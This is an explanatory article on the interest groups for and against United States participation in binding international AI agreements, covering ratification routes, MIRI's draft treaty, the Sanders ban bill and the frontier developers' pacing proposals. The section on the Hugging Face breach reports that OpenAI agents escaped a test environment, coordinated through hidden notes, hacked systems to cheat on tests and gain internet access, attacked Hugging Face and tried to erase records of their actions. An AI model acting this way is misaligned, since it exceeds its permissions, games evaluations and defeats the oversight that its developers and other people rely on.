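# Interest groups for and against United States participation in binding AI agreements

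## What a binding agreement would need in Washington, and where matters stand

A binding international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) creates legal obligations for the states that join it. Most of what governments have produced on advanced AI so far consists of pledges and declarations, which create no such obligations. Whether that changes depends on the United States more than on any other country, because an agreement without it would leave out most of what the agreement was meant to govern. The United States holds roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, against about 15 percent for China, according to UN figures summarized in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

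To join a binding AI agreement, a president would usually need votes in Congress, and organized groups would fight over those votes. They would include safety advocates, venture investors, defense contractors, unions, churches, and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The outcome would depend partly on these groups' arguments and money, and partly on how many votes the agreement needs and in which chamber.

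### Four kinds of agreement

People who speak of "an AI treaty" can mean at least four different things.

The most drastic proposal is a ban or halt on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. States would promise not to build it and to stop their companies from building it, either permanently or until some condition is met. A looser proposal is to set "red lines", things that no AI developer or user may do. According to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025), more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of the big developers, asked governments in September 2025 to agree on such lines by the end of 2026. With a few weeks left before that deadline, governments have not done so.

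A verified slowdown would let frontier development continue, but at a limited speed (the current term is "pacing"). It would have to include China, since American companies would not want to slow down alone. Each side would also need ways to check on the other, such as inspections or tracking AI chips.

Friendly governments could instead set up a standards body. Its members would agree on common tests for frontier models and tell each other about serious accidents. China could stay outside, which would make the body easier to negotiate but less useful for limiting a race between China and the United States.

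Limits on autonomous weapons, the fourth kind, concern armies more than laboratories. They would matter a great deal to a drone maker but have little effect on a chatbot company. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in his farewell address to world leaders in September 2026 that "killer robots" must have no place in the future.

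### Three routes to approval

The Constitution lets a president ratify an Article II treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present consent. If all 100 vote, 34 can defeat a treaty by denying it the 67 votes it needs. Opponents may not need that many, because a treaty goes first to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which has no deadline, and the chair can keep it there for years by never scheduling a vote. The House has no say, so a group that wants to block a treaty can concentrate on a third of the Senate.

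A congressional-executive agreement goes through both houses as ordinary legislation. Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement this way in 1993. The final votes need only simple majorities, but under Senate Rule XXII, ending debate on a bill takes three-fifths of all senators, normally 60. Opponents can therefore block an agreement with 41 senators or a majority of the House. Compared with a treaty, supporters need seven fewer votes in the Senate but must also win the House.

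The 60-vote hurdle is also easier to change than the two-thirds rule. It comes from the Senate's own procedure, which a majority can set aside, as majorities did for nominations in 2013 and 2017. President Trump has pressed Republican senators to do the same for legislation. Congress can also exempt one type of bill in advance, as it has done for trade deals, and could do so for an AI agreement.

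Under a sole executive agreement the president acts alone, so lobbyists need to persuade only the White House. But a president cannot use such an agreement to spend money that Congress has not appropriated, or to place new legal duties on private companies without authority from an existing law, and the next president can usually drop it. Arms control law also requires a treaty or an act of Congress for "militarily significant" limits on American forces or armaments, which would probably rule out this route for serious limits on autonomous weapons. Whether a frontier model could count as an armament is an open question, and opponents of a slowdown would have good reason to raise it.

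Approving an agreement by one of these routes may not be enough to carry it out. A treaty binds the United States toward other states, but it does not usually give a federal agency the power to license a developer, count its chips or inspect its data centers. Congress has to grant those powers in implementing legislation. If Congress approved the agreement itself by statute, it could grant them in the same bill. After a treaty vote, it would have to pass a separate bill through both houses, with the same 60-vote threshold in the Senate.

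Opponents who lost the first fight therefore get a second, easier one. Instead of defeating the bill outright, they can stall it, underfund the inspectors or write in exceptions. The Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress took another eighteen months to pass the implementing law, which let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

An AI agreement would depend unusually heavily on this second step, because so little domestic law exists that Congress would have to grant nearly every power to enforce it. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, Trump set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release. As Tanner and colleagues point out, the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

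### Why small groups and domestic votes carry so much weight

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave the standard account of which interest groups organize. He argued that small groups with large stakes do so more easily than large groups whose members each have only a little at stake.

Suppose a licensing rule would cost each of ten companies $100 million a year and would be worth $20 a year to each of 130 million households. The households would gain $2.6 billion a year in total and the companies would lose $1 billion, so the rule looks worthwhile overall. But each company has reason to spend millions to stop it, while no household has reason to spend even an afternoon supporting it. One more letter to a senator changes almost nothing, and the household gets its $20 anyway if other people get the rule passed.

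Applied to AI, this suggests that the companies facing the costs should beat a public that would gain some extra safety. This is a useful first guess, but it fits AI imperfectly for two reasons. Some of those companies are themselves asking for coordination. And a few rich donors can pay for a cause whose benefits are spread thinly over everyone, even though most of the people who benefit still have little reason to organize.

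The other idea comes from the political scientist Robert Putnam's 1988 article "Diplomacy and Domestic Politics". Putnam described negotiators as playing a two-level game, bargaining with foreigners at one table and with their own legislators and interest groups at another. They can sign only deals that the people at home will accept, a range Putnam called the "win-set".

Suppose Washington and Beijing are negotiating how many times a year each may inspect the other's data centers. Beijing will accept at most four inspections. The 67th senator, whose vote would carry a treaty, distrusts Beijing and wants at least six, so no treaty is possible. If the agreement goes through as ordinary legislation instead, and the 60th senator would settle for three, then three or four inspections would work, provided the House agrees.

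The choice of route changes which agreements are possible, and an interest group that sways a few senators can change what a negotiator is able to offer abroad. Putnam noticed that a narrow win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully tell the other side that the Senate would never accept a weaker text. But if the win-set is too narrow, the two sides cannot reach an agreement.

### The Hugging Face breach

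Nearly every camp in this debate cites a July 2026 security breach. AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test at OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They entered its servers on July 9. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI took responsibility on July 21, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026).

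The trouble had started in May, when OpenAI's researchers gave models tasks that should have been impossible within the limits of the test environment. Agents worked together and saved notes for one another about the weaknesses they found. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. Before the attack, they had hacked OpenAI's own systems to cheat on tests or get more internet access, and some tried to delete or alter the records of what they had done. OpenAI said that no human had directed these actions. It called the incident "unprecedented" in a statement quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

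The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, devoted its first thematic brief to the breach. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel also suggests there that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, since a local failure could spread across borders. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

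Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that this turns a company's failure into a technical mystery, and they would rather apply ordinary corporate liability. The facts are consistent with both readings. The agents did pursue aims that nobody had given them. But the panel names overlooked cybersecurity practice as the immediate lesson, and the remedies OpenAI announced, such as stricter isolation and tighter internet access, mostly change the models' surroundings. Both companies have their headquarters in the United States, so American law could have dealt with this incident by itself. The case for an international agreement therefore rests on what the next such incident might look like.

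### The position in December 2026

One binding treaty on AI exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. The Council, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature on September 5, 2024, and the Biden administration signed it that day. The United States has not ratified the convention, so it is not a party. There is no sign that any president has sent the Senate this or any other AI treaty for its consent. A president can also disown a signature by letter, as the Bush administration did in 2002 with the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court.

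The convention fits none of the four kinds of agreement described above, and ratifying it would change little for frontier developers. It mainly concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law in governments' own use of AI. It gives states latitude in how they deal with private companies and does not require them to apply it to national security work.

The Trump administration opposes going further. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau urged countries to "dispel the myth of AI global governance" on June 25, 2026, at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group on chip and AI supply chains. He named both the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China is setting up, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic growth, told the same summit that governments should approach AI "through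 the lens of opportunity".

Trump spoke more bluntly at the UN General Assembly on September 22, rejecting any "globalist scheme" to control AI and comparing those who warn about it with those who warn about climate change. But he promised some supervision at home through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) noted that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were on their way to the Security Council to ask for the kind of oversight he had just dismissed, and that he was due to meet Xi Jinping within days. Earlier that month, House Democrats circulated a letter from Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona asking Trump to lead an international effort on AI rules. Gold (2026) received a copy and reported on it in *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*.

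The day before Trump's speech, the leaders of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). A twenty-first country had joined by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The original signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain or France. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) notes that the idea resembles a global body Anthropic had proposed.

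Press accounts made the appeal sound firmer than it is. AFP's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) says the leaders urge "binding safety measures". The appeal does mention mandatory testing before release, but in a request to companies. Its request to UN members falls far short of a draft treaty. The leaders ask them only to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain capability thresholds.

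Gold (2026) seems to overstate the administration's isolation in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, which concluded that week that it stood nearly alone. At the June summit, 34 other countries had signed an American statement in favor of a pro-growth approach to AI. Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan all joined Pax Silica in June and then signed the September appeal. These governments, at least, are willing to work with Washington on chips while asking for oversight of frontier models, and a future administration that came to support such oversight would have willing partners.

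Two later initiatives address the subject, but neither is binding yet. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated November 9, commits its participants to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed and promised shutdown mechanisms, while the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak.

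On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek what the Prime Minister's Office calls a Manchester Compact, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It is still undecided whether the compact would create legal obligations. The United States belongs to the G20, so its government will have to respond to the proposal.

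## The case for an international ban or halt: safety groups and their allies

Several nonprofits, most of them American, want an agreement that would stop anyone from building superintelligence, which none of those initiatives would do. One has published a full treaty text, and since September 2026 two members of Congress have been promoting a bill that would write the ban into American law.

### The argument for stopping

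The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, makes the fullest argument for a ban or halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) begins with how developers make AI models. Engineers run a training process that sets hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and the model's behavior emerges from them. Because nobody writes that behavior line by line, engineers can't fix a model that misbehaves by correcting a faulty line, and they can't directly give it a particular goal. Models already lie to users and cheat on tasks, although their developers try to train this out of them.

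With today's models, developers can notice a failure and try again. The MIRI researchers expect much harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could no longer recover from a mistake. Such a system might wipe out humanity deliberately, to keep people from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that does not include human survival.

If a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere, Americans would be no safer if it were built abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together and left everyone else free to continue, the next contender might need a couple of years. So the agreement has to cover every state capable of building superintelligence, or put enough pressure on the holdouts to stop them. Executives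 who worry about the danger keep going because each expects the others to carry on regardless, and Elon Musk has given roughly this reason for staying in the race.

Supporters of a ban or halt argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be enough to justify one, because governments already impose strict rules on nuclear plants for risks hundreds of times less likely. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

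The survey is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it cannot show that a halt would remove the danger. Secret projects could evade an agreement, and the MIRI paper concedes that leaders might have to weigh the risk of such a project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The account of how training works is also much better supported than the forecast that nobody will learn to control the resulting systems in time. Safety groups and developers disagree mostly about that forecast.

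### Who is asking, and for what

The Future of Life Institute has assembled the broadest coalition. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but the laboratories did not pause. Its Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it.

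The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. It probably helped that the statement is short. It does not mention a treaty, inspections or China, so people can sign it without having a view on any of them.

The institute also supports smaller steps. After reports in May 2026 that the White House was considering a working group on testing models before release, the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, called the idea "enormously encouraging" and asked for a review process with real enforcement power (Hardin 2026, *White House working group on AI*). In September the institute cosponsored a New York forum where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on a treaty about autonomous weapons.

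A month before the superintelligence statement, different groups organized the call for red lines: the French group CeSIA, The Future Society and a research center at the University of California, Berkeley. They left governments to choose the lines but offered examples, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command and banning systems that copy themselves without permission or that nobody can shut down. Development that crossed none of the lines could continue, which may be why employees of the frontier developers felt able to sign.

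MIRI asks for AI development to halt, possibly for decades. ControlAI, a London campaign group, proposed a twenty-year ban on superintelligence in its 2024 plan *A Narrow Path*. By the end of 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands and holds street protests, wants a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general models until developers can show that the models are safe. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, wants the United States to pause first and then negotiate.

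The Center for AI Safety fits this list less well. In 2023 it published the one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of scientists and executives, that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. But its director, Dan Hendrycks, also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which relies heavily on rival states deterring each other from dangerous projects by threatening to sabotage them. A senator who accepted the center's view of the danger could still vote against a halt.

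Public Citizen, the consumer organization that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices, and they cite the companies' own warnings as evidence. A victory would bind the five defendants but no developers in China, which would give the defendants a strong reason to ask Washington for an agreement that held their foreign competitors to the same terms.

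### MIRI's draft agreement

The MIRI draft shows what a halt would involve in practice. Its authors call it illustrative and describe their numbers as best guesses.

**Control.** An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, governs the agreement. It acts by consensus, and either country can veto decisions of the technical body that handles daily operations. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would instead seat fifteen countries on the council and let a majority approve an inspection. The Senate would be less likely to approve that design, because other governments could outvote the United States on access to American data centers. The two-country council avoids this, but it gives China the same veto, so the United States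 would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies to catch cheating. The agreement expressly supports such independent checks.

The draft limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations. It bans any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. Further training of existing models may not exceed 10^23 operations.

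These limits are low. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from 2025, took about five times the permitted compute, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times. Frontier developers could keep selling their existing models, but they could improve them only modestly and could not train successors at close to the present scale. Companies that release open-weight models would face the same limits.

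Limits on training would be hard to enforce if nobody knew where the chips were. Each country would have to find its existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and move every large cluster into a monitored facility. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The alternative text gives countries 120 days to do this.

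The cutoff makes secret training slow. Sixteen H100s at their full rated speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so a run of 10^24 operations would take two years, or four at the half speed that Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate training costs. Someone could still connect many small clusters, and the draft includes rules on how chips may be networked that are meant to prevent this.

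In the United States, this provision would reach well beyond the AI laboratories. Nvidia and other chip designers would have to account for their sales. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other cloud companies would have inspectors in their data centers, as would any bank, university or hospital that owned a big enough cluster. The definition covers every supercomputer, including those the Department of Energy uses for nuclear weapons research. This seems more likely than anything else in the draft to turn defense-minded senators against it.

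**Research.** Better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by about threefold a year, according to Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over two years and no longer fall under the ban. The draft therefore also prohibits research that advances toward superintelligence or would undermine the inspections, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

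The paper suggests that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research it would restrict, few enough to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. In the United States, most of them work for technology companies and universities. The government already restricts the publication of some nuclear research, which is a precedent, but a ban on publishing algorithms would certainly face a First Amendment challenge. The paper acknowledges that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but says its other limits would fail without this one.

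**Enforcement.** Members would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. American equipment makers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research would lose any customers in those countries. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could start with diplomacy and sanctions and escalate to other means of disrupting the work. The paper does not specify how far members could go, but Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Opponents would quote that line often in a ratification debate.

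Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, cost industry and investors money, and create powers that a government could abuse. They answer the last point by arguing that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They also say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they propose to build up to it in stages, starting with transparency measures.

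### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

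The bill would permanently ban anyone in the United States from building or deploying superintelligence. The ban covers any system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

The first half of that definition seems to have changed. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which accompanied the announcement, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people. Because the earlier wording included "match", a prosecutor could have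 argued that the ban covered a product already on sale.

It is also unclear how the bill treats what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include a system's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill bans systems that display these characteristics, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. If Roll Call's account is right, the ban could cover existing models, since some of them deceive people.

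The bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 operations or more. That is ten times MIRI's limit but low by current standards. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, and would have to submit their plans before developing a model and get the department's final approval before releasing it.

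An industry that dislikes a new agency normally gains from keeping it short of money and staff. Under this arrangement, though, the pause would last until the agency worked, so the developers would want Congress to fund it quickly.

Individuals who violated the proposed ban on artificial superintelligence could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The sponsors also present the bill as holding Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to their own statements that they would stop or pause development if their models outpaced their safeguards.

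Another clause would make it American policy to seek agreements preventing superintelligence anywhere in the world, supported by export controls and coordination among allies. The new department would work on this with the State Department. The clause could not produce an agreement by itself, because presidents tend to treat such instructions from Congress as advice, and any text they negotiated would still need approval by one of the usual routes. But the bill would put in place much of what the United States needs to carry out an agreement at home, because a federal agency would already have the power to license developers and prosecute violators.

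Stan reports that Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on September 23. Roll Call described it that afternoon as still unnumbered. A bill gets its number when a member formally introduces it, so the filing may have come after the announcement. Roll Call mentioned no other sponsors. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and a bill that has not passed by then has to be reintroduced.

The endorsements came mostly from people inside the industry. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. It also describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that has failed to agree on much milder rules.

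Support from the right is harder to find. Bannon signed the 2025 statement, attended a September AI conference where Sanders also appeared, and shares Sanders's opposition to new data centers. None of this is an endorsement of a bill that would create a new federal department. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit but that his group preferred "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier, he had called on Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable, verifiable deal on AI. This suggests that some conservatives who would reject the Sanders bill might accept an agreement with China.

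### A halt, or something short of it

Steinhauser's answer reflects a long-standing split among people who take the danger seriously. Several of the most active safety groups in Washington do not ask for a halt. Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by former Oklahoma congressman Brad Carson, works for testing rules, transparency and export controls. Encode, which began as a youth organization, backed a California bill, vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024, that would have required safety measures for the largest models. The AI Policy Network lobbies Congress to prepare for superintelligence, so that the government could detect a loss of control and slow development later if necessary.

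Some of this disagreement is about tactics. Lobbyists can get a meeting with a Republican committee chair if they ask for mandatory testing, but may not get a second one if they ask to shut down frontier AI development. Halt advocates reply that politicians who hear modest requests will think the problem is modest. In September, on the day Sanders announced the ban, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams contrasted the bill with the ban.

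The two sides also disagree about how much time there is. If dangerous systems are several years away and there will be clear warning before they arrive, it makes sense to build up inspectors, tests and legal powers now and use them when needed. Scher and colleagues doubt there will be a warning, because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. They add that waiting makes a halt harder to enforce, because there will be more chips in more places and, once a dangerous model exists, governments will have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

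At the end of November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the second of two essays on pacing. Lifland (2026) set out the AI Futures Project's objections the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The group supports much of what Amodei wants in domestic law, including mandatory testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. Its main objection is that he seems to think the United States can make the risk very small largely by itself. Lifland expects that to take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China would allow, and so concludes that international coordination is probably necessary.

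Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve its future models. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. That estimate is a median from a model with wide uncertainty, but the true delay would have to be many times longer to amount to years.

Lifland also doubts a rule that Amodei favors, which would let the government block models whose abilities had outpaced their safety measures. So little is known about assessing these risks that regulators would face disputed judgments every time. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Like MIRI's limits on training, this cap would give inspectors a quantity they could measure.

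Lifland quotes Amodei's reply that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The point about authoritarian countries is a strong argument against an American pause that China does not join. It is weaker against MIRI's draft, under which China would stop at the same time and on the same terms. To defeat that proposal, Amodei must be right that it is not feasible because Beijing would refuse, or would cheat without being caught. He must also be right that safety is within reach. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Yet Mowshowitz agrees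 with him that states should stay free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause. The two camps would mostly be on the same side in a dispute over a domestic safety bill.

The AI Futures Project wants Washington to pause research immediately, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This plan also has a weak point, because it depends on reaching a deal before the American lead runs out. MIRI estimated in 2025 that the lead was about six months. By comparison, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated intermittently for nine years to reach the START treaty on nuclear weapons.

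## The case for a verified slowdown: the frontier developers

MIRI and Sanders want to stop the frontier developers, and several of these companies themselves say that AI is advancing too fast for safety work to keep up and that they would slow down if their rivals did. These developers want rules that bind every frontier developer and a way to check that each one obeys.

### Why nobody wants to go first

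A developer that slows down alone loses customers and investors to competitors that carry on, and dangerous models arrive almost as soon as they would have anyway. Anthropic made this argument in a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the main passages. Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, and that it expected to do so if other leading developers verifiably did too. A pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else. If the least careful developers used the time to catch up, everyone might end up less safe.

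A promise from each company would not solve this, because a company that secretly kept training while the others stopped would gain the most. Anthropic's conditions therefore require several well-funded laboratories, in more than one country, to stop on the same terms and confirm that the others have stopped. The laboratories would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

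The argument is sound within its limits, and the failure of the 2023 open letter supports it. Felstead thinks no laboratory paused then because none could be confident that the others would follow. But a company that had no wish to slow down could make the same conditional promise and never have to keep it, so what each company has specifically asked for matters more than its general support for a slowdown.

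### What the companies have asked for

As early as May, OpenAI proposed an international body led by the United States, with China as a member. Its policy paper of September 9, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, is vaguer and does not mention China. In it, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, writes that OpenAI will advocate "compatible international approaches" to measuring capabilities, managing risk and deciding when development should slow or stop. This falls short of asking for a binding agreement, because two countries can have compatible rules without being obliged to each other.

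OpenAI is firmer about domestic law. Lehane wants Congress to pass mandatory safety rules for the few laboratories that build the most capable systems, but not for startups. The company's earlier *Blueprint for Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* asks for common tests, independent assessments, incident reports and shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement. OpenAI also says it will slow or stop work on any system it cannot sufficiently safeguard. That promise does not depend on what competitors do, but OpenAI decides when it applies.

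Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began from a more adversarial view of China. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to airplanes and proposes that outside experts test each one for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei adds that the most powerful systems may soon look more like nuclear materials than airplanes, and might then need stricter rules.

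The June essay proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and Amodei hopes that the whole world eventually would. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition could not order an American company to stop anything. The Decoder called the proposal "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

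By September, Amodei's position had shifted. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had started to speed up AI development, and the Hugging Face breach had alarmed him. He worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

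Amodei also says he did not support the 2023 letter because the models of that time could not plan or deceive well enough to be worth studying for these dangers, so researchers would have had little to do with a pause. Today's models can, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair answer to the charge that he changed his mind as the danger became fashionable. It also means his proposals can be judged by whether they would provide roughly that much time.

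The essay appeared on Saturday, September 12. By that night, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, which many reports still call xAI) had publicly backed it, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Parekh also counts Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the supporters. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips train most of these models, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

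In 2025 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, suggested an international research center modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, together with an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 2026 he proposed a standards body. Such a body can write a test that every developer has to take, but it can't stop a developer that fails unless governments give it further powers.

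More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a separate statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei's September essay links to. In the passage quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they ask for government support for an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. This is a request to make a slowdown possible, not to begin one. The employees signed as individuals, so the statement doesn't commit their employers. But developers compete hard for researchers, and an employer that lobbied against an agreement would find so many signatories awkward to ignore.

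### Amodei's three steps

Under the first step of the September plan, each company gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Amodei borrows the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators. Any later limit on speed would depend on these evaluators, because confirming that a company has slowed down requires seeing what it is training.

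In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits on how fast AI may advance unchecked. They would need help from their governments, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. In the third step, the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

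Congress could carry out much of the second step with an ordinary domestic law, because most frontier developers in democratic countries are American. American courts could enforce that law, and evaluators could already be working on site. The third step needs an agreement with a rival whose courts and companies Americans have little reason to trust. Without that agreement, the second step could last only as long as the American lead. Amodei says the steps need not come in strict order, and that some may prove much harder than others.

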